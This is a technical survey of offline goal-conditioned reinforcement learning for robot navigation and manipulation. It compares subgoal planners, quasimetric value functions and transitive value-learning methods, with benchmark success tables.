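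Ahn and colleagues traced the bad subgoals to errors in how the value function orders states. V(s, g) should rise steadily as the agent follows the best route to the goal. HIQL's values did so near the goal but often rose and fell farther away. If the state k steps ahead on the right route has a lower value than the current state, training gives it little weight as a subgoal, even though the network should learn to produce it.

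The remedy, OTA, trains a separate value function for the upper network. It uses the same loss as HIQL but replaces the next state s′ with the state n steps later in the recording, or with the goal if the recording reaches it sooner. The reward is then −1 per jump instead of per step, so at n = 20 a goal 2,000 steps away is 100 jumps away. With γ = 0.99, the correct values at 2,000 and 1,900 steps from the goal differ by about 1.9 with 20-step jumps, compared with less than a millionth with one-step updates.

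Weaker discounting alone would also spread out the distant values, so Ahn and colleagues tested HIQL with γ raised to match OTA. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its last two columns show how often the value rose, as it should, between two states k steps apart on a good route.

| Dataset | HIQL | HIQL, weaker discounting | OTA | Correct order, HIQL | Correct order, OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
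| antmaze-large-explore | 4 | 3 | 75 | 75% | 97% |
| antmaze-giant-stitch | 2 | 0 | 37 | 91% | 94% |
| humanoidmaze-large-stitch | 12 | 22 | 57 | 76% | 89% |
| humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 28 | 2 | 79 | 71% | 94% |

Weaker discounting helped on only one dataset. A likely reason is that one-step updates pass information about a goal 2,000 steps away through 2,000 successive estimates, each with its own error, while 20-step jumps need only 100. But beyond a certain jump length n, the order of the values got worse again.

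Better ordering doesn't explain all of the improvement, since success on *antmaze-giant-stitch* rose from 2% to 37% while the ordering hardly changed. HIQL's 28% in the last row is well above the 4% that Opryshko and colleagues measured, but OTA leads by a wide margin in both sets of experiments.

### Predicting where the policy will end up

LEAP scores the second leg of a plan as if the agent will start it exactly at the first subgoal, although the policy may stop short or drift to one side. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict where the policy will take the agent. Given a state, an action, the policy's subgoal and a discount factor β, the network generates one possible state at a random later moment, on average 1/(1 − β) steps ahead (50 steps for β = 0.98, 100 for β = 0.99). The model is called "jumpy" because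 it skips the states in between.

The planner uses this model both to propose subgoals and to test them.

1. Generate candidate sequences of subgoals. In mazes, the model produces 256 of them by jumping repeatedly under a policy aimed at the final goal. For tasks with cubes, it produces 1,024 by predicting where the recorded behaviour in general might lead.
2. For each sequence, predict where the policy will be after pursuing the first subgoal, then continue from that predicted state with the second subgoal, and so on.
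3. Score the sequence by (1/(1 − γ)) Σ w_k r(S_k), where S_k is the state predicted for subgoal k, r is the reward there, and the weight w_k is that subgoal's share of the plan's discounted time.
4. Start on the best sequence and plan again later from the new state.

With two subgoals, γ = 0.995 and β = 0.98 for the first, the first subgoal has a weight of 0.25 and the second has a weight of 0.75. The second counts for more because, under the plan, the agent pursues it indefinitely.

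Farebrother and colleagues tested the planner on five types of policy that they had already trained. The table shows the percentage success rates for a flat imitation policy and a two-level one, without and with planning.

| Task | Flat imitation | Two-level imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 49 → 85 | 94 → 94 |
| Ant, large maze | 18 → 73 | 78 → 92 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 → 3 | 42 → 79 |
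| Two cubes | 15 → 97 | 76 → 77 |
| Three cubes | 9 → 92 | 64 → 83 |
| Four cubes | 0 → 76 | 24 → 67 |

The cube results matter most, because graph search had not improved GCIQL's policy on three cubes. The data evidently contain enough information for a planner, at least with an additional model trained on them. Planning helped the flat policy far less in the giant maze. This may be because the candidate subgoals in the maze come from simulating the same policy on its way to the final goal, so if it goes in the wrong direction, most of the subgoals will lie in that direction too.

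The planner with the two-level policy also beat HIQL, by 79% to 65% in the giant maze and by 67% to 0% with four cubes. That comparison doesn't show the effect of planning alone, because the two-level policy already did much better than HIQL on cubes without planning. Farebrother and colleagues list its success with four cubes without planning as 24% in one place and 34% in another. Their comparisons using the same policies are more informative. On long tasks, planning a sequence of subgoals did 89% better in relative terms than choosing one subgoal and keeping it, and 201% better than planning individual actions with a one-step model.

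### A nearer target for action search

Searching over individual actions can still work on long tasks if the target is close. LeWorldModel is a world model that represents camera images as codes. Its planner uses the cross-entropy method to search for an action sequence whose final predicted code is as close as possible to the goal image's code. In a medium point maze, the planner reached only 13% of goals 200 steps away.

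*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) attributes the failure to the score. The test takes two neighbouring recorded states and checks whether the one whose code is closer to the goal's code is really nearer to the goal. In this maze, the code distance was right 99% of the time for goals five steps away but only 59% at 30 steps, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

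Graph Anchors leaves the world model unchanged and does use a graph, the one of recorded frames described earlier. It finds the shortest path from the current frame to the goal and picks a frame about 30 steps ahead as the target, or *anchor*. It then searches for an action sequence that passes as close to the anchor as possible, and repeats the process from the new state. Success rose to 85% at 200 steps in the medium maze, and from 8% to 87% at 400 steps in the large one.

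In the medium maze, nearly all of the gain came from changing the target from the distant goal to anchors. With LeWorldModel's original scoring rule, anchors raised success from 12% to 85%, while the new scoring rule aimed at the distant goal reached only 9%. More search helps little when the score can't distinguish good plans from bad ones. Doubling the length of the action sequences and more than tripling the number of samples raised success to 28%, compared with 89% for ordinary anchors in the same runs.

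Tasks that involve moving objects require different settings. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the shortest path often jumped between recordings in which the block lay in different places, with no recorded push connecting them. Weighting such jumps three times as heavily as recorded moves and placing the anchor 10 steps ahead raised success from 30% to 71%. In the large maze, where stitching recordings together is essential, the same settings reduced success to 13%. On a cube task, Graph Anchors reached 39%, compared with 53% for a planner that follows a single recording but must know in advance how many steps the task takes. Many of the failures on the cube task occurred because the robot never touched the cube.

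The table separates the choices that each method makes by comparison from those it takes directly from a network.

| Method | Searched at run time | Basis of the score | Predicted without comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Sequences of subgoal codes | Largest shortfall on any leg, realism | Actions |
| Sub-goal trees, point | Midpoints on a grid | Cost of the two halves | Actions |
| Sub-goal trees, robot arm | Nothing | Route cost, in training only | Midpoints |
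| Divide-and-conquer tree search | Midpoints, in a tree of tasks | Product of success probabilities | Which midpoints to try first, actions |
| HIQL and OTA | Nothing | Progress in value, in training only | Subgoals, actions |
| Jumpy world models | Sequences of subgoals | Reward in predicted states | Candidate subgoals, later states, actions |
| Graph Anchors | Paths through recorded frames, then action sequences | Path length, then closest approach to the anchor | Results of actions |

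## What does a quasimetric value function guarantee?

The planners described so far work around errors in a learned distance. A quasimetric network rules out one kind of error before training starts, because its distances always satisfy the triangle inequality. The distances are therefore consistent with one another, though they can still be wrong, and a shortest-path search cannot reduce any of them by going through intermediate states.

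### Optimal distances and policy distances

Optimal distances obey the triangle inequality because the best way to reach a goal can't be slower than going through a waypoint. This holds even when actions have random outcomes, if the distance is the smallest expected number of steps. The distances of an imperfect policy may break the inequality. Wang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring, where the agent can stay put or move on to the next state. The policy moves on when its task is to get from state 1 to state 2 or from 2 to 3, but stays put when its task is to get from 1 to 3. Its distances are 1, 1 and infinity. (The published proof prints the last pair in reverse order, which would not violate the inequality.)

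*Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards* (Valieva and Banerjee, 2024) calls this policy extreme and proves that some imperfect policies obey the inequality. The proof assumes that, for some positive number c, the policy's shortfall (the gap between its return and the best possible return) is between c and 2c for every start and goal. A trip through a waypoint then has two shortfalls, which add up to at least 2c, while the direct trip has one shortfall of at most 2c. However, this condition excludes the policies that planners are meant to help. A policy that is almost perfect at short range has a shortfall near zero there, so c must be near zero, and the policy would have to be almost perfect at long range too.

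### The equivalence theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that optimal goal-conditioned value functions and quasimetrics are the same set of functions, apart from a minus sign. In their setting, a goal is a complete state, no move has a negative cost, and the agent minimises its total cost until it first reaches the goal.

In every such environment, −V* is a quasimetric. This follows from the waypoint argument and V*(s, s) = 0. Conversely, every quasimetric d is the −V* of some environment. To construct it, let the agent jump from any state s to any other state s′ with reward −d(s, s′). By the triangle inequality, no series of jumps has a higher total reward than the direct jump, so −V* is exactly d.

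This construction requires undiscounted costs, although Wang and colleagues say it works with any discount factor. Suppose d(a, b) and d(b, c) are both 1 and d(a, c) is 2. At γ = 0.9, jumping from a to b and then to c costs 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the optimal cost from a to c is no longer 2.

The theorem means that limiting a network to quasimetrics excludes only functions that could not be correct in any environment, provided the network can represent all quasimetrics. No such restriction is possible with a single fixed goal, because any function of the state can then be an optimal value function. But the theorem doesn't identify the right quasimetric for a particular environment. A distance of zero between all states also qualifies as a quasimetric, so the network has to learn the right one from the training data.

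### Pulling states apart

Wang and colleagues' training method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), solves a constrained problem:

maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states,

subject to d(s, s′) ≤ c(s, s′) for every recorded transition,

where c(s, s′) is the known cost of the transition, usually 1.

Every recorded path from s to g sets an upper limit on d(s, g), and the maximisation pushes the distance up to the lowest limit. If one path takes 32 steps and another takes 40, the result is 32. The states are like beads, and the transitions are like strings that can't stretch. If you pull two beads as far apart as they will go, the gap equals the length of the shortest chain of strings between them. Unlike a string, a transition limits the distance in one direction only.

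With sufficient data and a network that can represent every quasimetric, the solution is exactly −V*. The proof assumes that actions have predictable outcomes. In practice, QRL minimises the following expression over the network's weights while maximising it over λ ≥ 0:

−E[φ(d(s, g))] + λ · (E[max(0, d(s, s′) − c(s, s′))²] − ε²).

Here E is an average over the data, and λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on the constraint that is adjusted during training. While the average squared excess is above ε², λ rises and training concentrates on shortening the learned distances across recorded transitions. Once it drops below ε², λ falls and training puts more weight on pushing states apart. The function φ levels off at large distances, so with Wang and colleagues' settings, a pair of states already 1,000 steps apart gets less than 1% of the push that a nearby pair gets.

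Wang and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their result, in which each one-step distance may be too long by up to ε. No learned distance can exceed 1 + ε times the true one. The bound on underestimates is much looser. The share of pairs whose learned distance is more than δ steps below this upper limit is at most ε/δ times the average true distance. At the experiments' setting of ε = 0.25 and an average distance of 100 steps, up to half of all pairs could be more than 50 steps below the limit. The theorem therefore does little to rule out false shortcuts, which are underestimates.

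To choose actions, the agent also needs to know where each action leads. QRL encodes states as vectors and trains a second network to predict the vector that follows each action. The policy learns to pick the action whose predicted result is closest to the goal. If the predicted and true vectors are within δ of each other in both directions, the triangle inequality ensures that the prediction error changes the distance to any goal by at most δ, however far away the goal is. But two actions may lead to states whose distances to the goal differ by only two steps, as in the example of the agent on a line. To rank such actions reliably, δ must be below 1 and the learned distances must be about as accurate.

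### What the experiments compared

Wang and colleagues first tested QRL on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided positions and velocities into 25,600 states so they could compute the correct answers, and collected about 200,000 transitions from a car driven at random. The car had 200 steps to reach the hilltop or one of nine other states. A planner with full knowledge of the dynamics scores 100 in the table. *Contrastive RL* learns to distinguish states that come later in the same recording from unrelated ones, so its distances reflect the behaviour in the data.

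| Method | Hilltop | Nine other states |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 96 | 86 |
| QRL with a symmetric distance | 96 | 73 |
| Q-learning | 89 | 22 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96 | 86 |
| Contrastive RL | 84 | 54 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric network | 84 | 72 |
| Exact planning over recorded transitions | 69 | 76 |

On the nine other states, a quasimetric network raised Q-learning's score from 22 to 86, the same as QRL's. The network's structure therefore explains the whole improvement in control here, although QRL learned faster and its distances were more accurate. Both methods also beat an exact planner limited to recorded transitions, so the networks must have generalised to moves that the random driver never made.

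The training objective mattered more when a simulated robot arm gathered its own data. QRL learned to push an object with about a fifth of the data that contrastive RL needed. DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, was among the worst performers when it used a quasimetric network. Wang and colleagues attribute this to DDPG having to represent the values of every intermediate policy, since those values may not be quasimetrics.

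In D4RL's point mazes, where a hand-written controller scores 100, QRL averaged 163 on random goals and contrastive RL averaged 151. The gap was much wider on the mazes' original fixed goals, where QRL averaged 142 and contrastive RL averaged 62. The agent recorded in the dataset had not been trying to reach those fixed goals.

### Networks that cannot break the inequality

QRL uses an *interval quasimetric embedding*, which Wang and Isola designed for this purpose in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022). An ordinary network first turns each state into a table of numbers. Each pair of matching entries in two states' tables then defines an interval, which runs from the first state's number up to the second's and is empty if the second is smaller. Each row's distance is the total length that its intervals cover (*Learning The Minimum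 Action Distance*, 2025).

Suppose a row is (0, 1, 5) for state x and (3, 4, 2) for state y. From x to y, the first two intervals are 0 to 3 and 1 to 4, and the third is empty. Together they cover 0 to 4, so the distance is 4. From y to x, only the third interval is nonempty. It runs from 2 to 5, so the distance is 3.

The triangle inequality holds because going from x to y through a waypoint w covers every point that going directly covers. If a column's interval from x to y covers a point, then w's number in that column is either above the point, in which case the interval from x to w covers it, or not, in which case the interval from w to y does. The final distance combines the rows, for example by averaging them, which preserves the inequality.

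Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add a symmetric distance and a one-way term:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + max over i of max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)),

where φ (unrelated to QRL's φ) and h are learned functions. If the symmetric part is 5, h(x) = (7, 2) and h(y) = (3, 3), then the distance is 5 + 4 = 9 from x to y and 5 + 1 = 6 from y to x.

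Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough components hᵢ, this formula can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a bounded, closed set of states. The one-way term is enough by itself, because each hᵢ(x) can be the true distance from x to a landmark. By the triangle inequality, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y) is then never more than the distance from x to y, and it equals that distance when the landmark is y. The symmetric term is included to speed up learning.

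However, their full network loses part of the guarantee because it encodes the goal together with the current state. The same goal therefore has a different vector for each starting state, so the triangle inequality may not hold between states even though it holds between vectors.

### Why search returns the direct edge

Suppose that a planner may use every edge and that the edge lengths obey the triangle inequality. For any path s → v₁ → v₂ → … → g, applying the inequality to one waypoint at a time gives

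d(s, g) ≤ d(s, v₁) + d(v₁, g) ≤ d(s, v₁) + d(v₁, v₂) + d(v₂, g) ≤ … ≤ the length of the whole path.

The direct edge is therefore always a shortest path, and the search returns it unless another path ties. Search can change the agent's behaviour only through a cap on edge length that removes the direct edge, a penalty on long edges, or a rule that breaks ties in favour of waypoints. With perfect distances, every waypoint on a shortest route produces a tie, but learned distances rarely tie exactly.

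This applies to incorrect distances too. In the earlier example, a false shortcut made A and C appear 3 steps apart instead of 16, and the search returned a 19-step route to a goal 32 steps away. If a quasimetric network makes the same mistake, its direct estimate from S to G can't exceed 8 + 3 + 8 = 19. The network's structure spreads the error to every pair of states whose route could use the shortcut, before any search.

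An ordinary network can give inconsistent estimates, such as 60 steps for a direct trip and 20 for each half. A search without a cap can correct these, and SoRB's Floyd–Warshall table does so for all the nodes in its graph. A quasimetric network has no such inconsistencies to correct. TTGS still improved QRL's results in the giant point and ant mazes because it penalizes long edges, deliberately making the edge weights violate the triangle inequality. With τ = 12, a single 18-step edge has a weight of about 570,000, while two 9-step edges have a total weight of 18.

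Wang and colleagues point out that a learned quasimetric can also guide A* search. A* always explores next the node with the smallest sum of the distance so far and the estimated distance remaining. It finds a shortest path if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance. Any quasimetric that exactly satisfies QRL's one-step constraints meets this condition, even if it greatly underestimates long distances. If the edges are recorded transitions, an underestimate can slow the search down but can't add a false edge to the route.

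### Distances for random outcomes

QRL's constraint treats every recorded outcome as one that the agent can obtain whenever it likes, which is wrong if the outcome was a matter of luck. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, address this with the *successor distance*. Let p(g | s) be the probability of finding the agent at g at a random future moment if it starts at s, where each additional step into the future is γ times as likely. The distance is

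d(s, g) = min over policies of log[ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ].

Dividing by p(g | s) alone would make the result depend on how long the agent stays at g and how often it returns. The numerator cancels this dependence and leaves a distance of −log E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g. When T is deterministic, the distance is T log(1/γ).

The triangle inequality holds because going through w is one way to reach g, so the best achievable E[γ^T] for the whole trip is at least the product of the best values for its two legs. Taking −log turns the product into a sum. The smallest expected number of steps also obeys the inequality, but it is infinite if there is any unavoidable chance of never arriving. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of arriving in 10 steps and otherwise never arrives. At γ = 0.99, its successor distance equals that of a trip that always takes 79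 steps.

The method, contrastive metric distillation (CMD), learns this distance by training a quasimetric network with the contrastive objective. In D4RL's large ant mazes, its one-step version succeeded 68% and 75% of the time, compared with 53% and 52% for QRL. Myers and colleagues used only small networks, and these mazes don't test random outcomes. The distance is also defined using the best policy for each goal, but in practice contrastive learning estimates the probabilities under the policy that collected the data.

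*Temporal metric distillation* (TMD) aims to close this gap. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, start from the contrastive distance and add two conditions:

d(s, (s, a)) = 0 and

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ · E[exp(−d(s′, g))],

where (s, a) stands for being in state s and having chosen action a. The first condition makes choosing an action free. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) then can't exceed d((s, a), g) for any action, including the best one. The second condition averages over the possible next states s′, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability.

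If the data cover every state and action, repeatedly applying these conditions and the triangle inequality leads to the optimal successor distance. The practical version only penalises violations, with a weight chosen according to how much randomness and stitching the task is likely to involve. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Dataset | QRL | CMD | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-stitch | 18 | 29 | 37 |
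| antmaze-giant-stitch | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| humanoidmaze-medium-stitch | 18 | 65 | 69 |
| humanoidmaze-large-stitch | 4 | 9 | 23 |

TMD does better on all four, but it almost never gets the ant through the giant maze, even though its distances are guaranteed to be optimal in theory. Its advantage is clearer in the teleport mazes, where outcomes are random.

### Longer steps and physical limits

In QRL, a distance of 1,000 steps depends on a chain of 1,000 one-step constraints. *Multistep quasimetric estimation*, which Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, also learns from longer stretches. It picks a state w that comes k steps after s in a recording, where k is random, and trains the network towards

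exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γ^k · E[exp(−d(w, g))].

Some updates still use k = 1. With longer jumps, information about a distant goal passes through fewer estimates, as it does in OTA. But the recorded agent may have wasted time between s and w. If it took 60 steps to cover a stretch that can be covered in 20, the update treats the stretch as 60 steps long, and the network has to use the triangle inequality and the one-step updates to find the shorter route.

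The guarantee is correspondingly weaker than TMD's. For a finite set of states and data that cover every action, Zheng and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data, but not that it is optimal. In experiments, the method outperformed earlier offline methods on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and stitched skills together on a real robot arm.

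QRL's constraints also cover only the transitions in the data, so the network has to extrapolate how distances change in other directions. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability* (Yamada, Pence and Singh, 2026) replaces them with a constraint based on the displacements the body can make within k steps. Its method, ReQRL, fits a linear model of the dynamics to the data and uses it to estimate all of these displacements. It then requires the best one to reduce the predicted distance by exactly k steps, where the reduction is calculated from the distance's gradient at the current state.

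The length of k matters for bodies such as cars. A car can't move sideways in one step, but it can end up slightly to one side by turning, driving forward, turning back and reversing. A constraint on single steps would miss this movement. ReQRL also estimates where the walls are from the places the recorded agent visited, and penalises distances that decrease towards a wall.

The table compares success rates. EikHiQRL, an earlier variant, assumes that the agent can move equally fast in every direction.

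| Dataset | QRL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL | Graph-Assisted Stitching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant-stitch | 59 | 60 | 81 | 71 |
| antmaze-giant-stitch | 0 | 41 | 67 | 72 |
| antmaze-large-explore | 0 | 9 | 83 | 92 |
| humanoidmaze-large-stitch | 3 | 63 | 89 | 82 |

The comparison with QRL overstates the effect of the new constraint, because ReQRL also has an upper network that predicts subgoals, as HIQL does. EikHiQRL has the same policy structure as ReQRL, so the 26-point gap between them on *antmaze-giant-stitch* is a better measure. In that maze, the ant touched a wall in 4% of its steps with ReQRL, 7% with EikHiQRL and 16% with QRL. In a giant maze with a simulated car and only short recordings to train on, ReQRL succeeded 45% of the time, Graph-Assisted Stitching 31% and EikHiQRL 5%.

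ReQRL therefore roughly matches a graph planner without searching at run time. But it has extra help, because Yamada and colleagues choose in advance which coordinates matter for the goal, and the method maps the walls in those coordinates. This is straightforward for a position in a maze but much harder for camera images.

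## Can a policy learn to act as if it had planned?

A planner adds nothing to a policy that takes the same action whether its goal is the final destination or a waypoint on the way there. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) call this property *planning invariance*. They link it to *horizon generalisation*, which means succeeding at distant goals after training only on nearby ones. A policy with both properties would have the benefits of search without searching at run time.

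### Two definitions and two theorems

A policy π is invariant under a planner if, for every state s and goal g,

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w), where w = PLAN(s, g).

The planner doesn't have to be good. Every policy is invariant under a planner that always returns the final goal. Myers and colleagues focus mainly on planners that choose w to minimise d(s, w) + d(w, g) for some quasimetric d. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least d(s, g), and the two are equal when w lies on a shortest path from s to g under d.

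A policy has horizon generalisation if, for a fixed distance c, being optimal for every start and goal less than c apart makes it optimal for every start and goal, however far apart they are. The policy must already handle short trips everywhere, so the definition doesn't cover rooms in which the agent has never practised.

Both theorems concern a *greedy* policy, which picks the action with the smallest d(s, a, g), the distance to the goal after committing to action a. Their simplest forms assume that actions have predictable outcomes.

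The *invariance theorem* says that for every planner of this kind, some greedy policy is invariant under it. Suppose that a is a best action towards the waypoint w, so that d(s, a, w) = d(s, w). Then

d(s, a, g) ≤ d(s, a, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, w) + d(w, g) = d(s, g).

No action can do better than d(s, g), so a is also a best action towards g. But a best action towards g isn't always a best action towards the waypoint. If two equally short routes lead around a block, both first moves are best for the goal, but only one is best for a waypoint on the left-hand route. The theorem therefore guarantees only that some way of breaking ties makes the policy invariant.

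According to the *doubling theorem*, a greedy policy that is optimal for all state-goal pairs less than c steps apart is optimal for all pairs. Suppose c is 10 and the goal is 16 steps away.

1. Pick a waypoint w on a shortest path, 8 steps from the start.
2. The policy is optimal for goals less than 10 steps away, so its action towards w is optimal.
3. By the invariance theorem, the same action is optimal towards the goal.
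4. The argument works from every state and for every goal less than 20 steps away, so the policy is optimal within 20 steps.

Repeating the argument extends the radius to 40 steps, then 80, and it reaches 1,280 after seven doublings. Without planning invariance there is no such guarantee, because a policy could be perfect up to some distance and still choose a wrong action for a goal one step farther away.

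Step 1 needs a waypoint partway along the route, but under a learned quasimetric there may not be one. For example, if every true distance above 10 is replaced with 10, the result still obeys the triangle inequality and is exact for all pairs at most 10 steps apart. But for a goal 100 steps away, the states on either side of the agent both appear to be 10 steps from the goal, so a greedy policy can't tell which way to go. A waypoint 8 steps along the route doesn't help, because going through it appears to take 8 + 10 = 18 steps, while going directly to the goal appears to take only 10.

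Myers and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the greedy policy with the exact successor distance, but that policy is already optimal however far away the goal is. Learned distances can satisfy the triangle inequality and still be too short for distant goals.

### How far success extends

Since no trained network will meet these conditions exactly, Myers and colleagues also consider a policy that loses some of its success each time the distance doubles. It always reaches goals within a distance c₀, and each doubling multiplies its success rate by a *retention factor* η. Its *reach* is its success rate added up over all distances. In units of c₀, the worst case is

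1 + η(2 − 1) + η²(4 − 2) + η³(8 − 4) + …

Each term covers a band of distances twice as wide as the one before, with a success rate η times as high, so each term after the first two is 2η times the previous one. If η is below 1/2, the terms shrink and the total is 1 + η/(1 − 2η), which is 1.125 for η = 0.1 and 3 for η = 0.4. At η = 1/2, each band after the first adds 1/2, so the total grows without limit.

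A policy with infinite reach can still fail to get to distant goals most of the time. Ten doublings take the distance from 10 steps to 10,240. At that distance, a policy with η = 0.5 would succeed 0.1% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 about 11% of the time.

To measure these properties, Myers and colleagues first used a small maze with a table of distances instead of a network. They collected 3,000 random walks of 50 steps, and only 14% of start-goal pairs had a walk that led from the start to the goal. They filled the table with the average travel times between states in these walks, then repeatedly shortened each entry wherever a route through another state was faster. This shortening is essentially the Floyd–Warshall calculation that SoRB uses, so the planning was done before the agent moved. The resulting policy generalised almost perfectly to distant goals, and adding a planner didn't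 improve it.

They repeated the test with small networks trained by contrastive RL. η was about 0.8 for a quasimetric network (CMD), about 0.5 for networks that use straight-line distance between learned vectors, and lower for an ordinary network. Policies with a higher η also kept more of their success when the planner was removed. This supports the link between the two properties, but the test covered only five trained policies in one simple maze.

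A policy that moved at random was an exception. It was perfectly invariant because it ignored its goal, but it generalised poorly. It often missed even nearby goals, so it didn't meet the starting condition of the doubling theorem.

In a harder test, a simulated ant trained on goals up to 10 metres away and then tried to reach more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the type of network affected its success, and no method generalised perfectly. When the distance doubled in a winding ant maze and with a humanoid, the quasimetric version again kept more of its success than ordinary contrastive RL did.

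### Why search still helps a quasimetric policy

A quasimetric network isn't enough for planning invariance, since search can still help QRL a lot. In experiments by Opryshko and colleagues, TTGS raised QRL's success rate from 55.3% to 93.2% on *pointmaze-giant-stitch* and from 2.0% to 52.2% on *antmaze-giant-stitch*. Violations of the triangle inequality can't explain these gains, because QRL has almost none. The table shows how often triples of states violated the inequality and the average size of the violations in steps.

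| Algorithm and dataset | Any three states | Three nearby states | Success without → with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRL, antmaze-giant-stitch | 0.7%, 0.001 steps | 0.2%, 0.002 steps | 2.0 → 52.2 |
| HIQL, antmaze-giant-stitch | 1.3%, 588 steps | 9.1%, 1.2 steps | 1.4 → 78.6 |
| GCIQL, antmaze-giant-stitch | 5.6%, 575 steps | 8.2%, 1.2 steps | 0.0 → 32.7 |
| QRL, humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 0.7%, 0.001 steps | 0.3%, 0.002 steps | 0.5 → 4.1 |
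| HIQL, humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 0.2%, 586 steps | 13.4%, 3.1 steps | 4.4 → 78.1 |
| GCIQL, humanoidmaze-giant-stitch | 0.4%, 576 steps | 8.3%, 1.2 steps | 0.2 → 0.2 |

QRL's violations are so small that they are probably rounding errors. The size of the violations doesn't predict how much search helps. HIQL and GCIQL have similar violations in the ant maze, but HIQL gained more than twice as much from search.

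These results don't contradict the invariance theorem, which covers only planners that minimise the policy's own distance. TTGS minimises penalised edge weights, so it can change what QRL does. No planner can improve on a policy that already takes shortest routes, so if the change helps, either the distances are wrong, or the policy doesn't follow them, or both.

QRL may underestimate long distances, as in the example where every distance above 10 became 10. Its training pushes distant states apart only weakly, so it does little to correct these underestimates. The penalty makes the planner build long routes out of short distances, which are probably more accurate. If this is the explanation, the hops on a planned path should add up to many more steps than QRL's direct estimate. With exact distances, the two numbers would be almost the same. One could check this from the trained network without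 running the agent.

Alternatively, the policy may make poor use of good distances. QRL's policy is a separate network, and far from the goal a small error can reverse its choice of action. To test this, researchers could have the agent compare many possible actions at each step and take the one with the smallest predicted distance to the final goal. If search then improved performance only slightly, the problem was in the policy network.

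Opryshko and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty only with HIQL, so their results can't distinguish between these two explanations for QRL. But their success rates allow a rough comparison using Myers and colleagues' measure, the share of success that a policy keeps without the planner. In the giant point maze with stitch data, QRL kept 59%, the highest share of the five algorithms. OTA kept 49%, and the others kept 8% or less. In the ant maze with the same layout, QRL kept only 4%, while OTA kept 50%.

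This pattern suggests that QRL struggles partly because the ant is harder to control than a point and has many more states where the distance network can be wrong. OTA's network doesn't enforce the triangle inequality, so learning better long-range values can also bring a policy closer to planning invariance.

### Joining paths during training

Instead of building the triangle inequality into a network, researchers can use it as a training rule. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, start from this update:

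V(s, g) ← 1 if s = g

V(s, g) ← γ if a single action leads from s to g

V(s, g) ← max over w of V(s, w) · V(w, g) otherwise

Since V = γ^d, multiplying two values adds their distances, and taking the maximum over waypoints gives the shortest route through one. Training therefore computes the same thing as a shortest-path search.

The main attraction is a smaller *bootstrap depth*, the number of successive estimates that a value depends on. For a goal 1,024 steps away, one-step updates need a chain of about 1,000 estimates, while updates that each join two equal halves of a path need only about 10.

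When a network estimates the values, a maximum over all states tends to pick waypoints whose values are overestimated. Transitive RL therefore chooses the waypoint w only from the part of the recording between s and g, and replaces the maximum with the same kind of asymmetric loss that HIQL uses. It can also give shorter stretches more weight, because the values of longer ones depend on them.

Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, point out that Transitive RL trains on long and short stretches in no particular order, so a long value may depend on short ones that the network hasn't learned yet. Their method, DCRL, splits a recorded stretch at its midpoint, splits each half again, and continues down to single steps. It then trains on the single steps first and works up to the whole stretch, using

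V(s, g) ← V(s, w) · V(w, g), where w is the midpoint.

This update takes no maximum, so it can't favour waypoints with overestimated values. But it learns the length of the recorded route, which may not be the shortest. DCRL therefore adds a second update, which pushes V(s, g) up towards γⁿ · V(s₊ₙ, g), where s₊ₙ is the state n steps later in the recording and g can come from anywhere in the dataset. This lets DCRL find routes that combine recordings.

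DCRL depends heavily on training order. In the giant humanoid maze, training on long stretches before short ones cut success from 93% to 18%, while splitting at random points instead of midpoints barely changed it (92%). Both updates also mattered. Across ten standard OGBench tasks, average success fell from 68% to 45% without the second update, and to 39% when DCRL sampled stretches independently instead of working through the tree.

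Jeon and Lee measured how errors grow in an artificial environment where they could calculate the correct values. With n = 64 and a task of 2,048 steps, ordinary n-step updates have a bootstrap depth of 31 and DCRL has a depth of 5. As the task grew from 256 to 2,048 steps, DCRL's error stayed almost flat, while the errors of n-step updates and Transitive RL rose quickly.

The next table gives success rates in per cent on five difficult OGBench tasks, four of them with datasets of about a billion steps. SHARSA, a hierarchical method, had the best previous average.

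| Task | One-step updates | n-step updates | QRL | Transitive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 78 | 3 | 79 | 42 | 93 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 0 | 97 | 90 | 100 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 0 | 51 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
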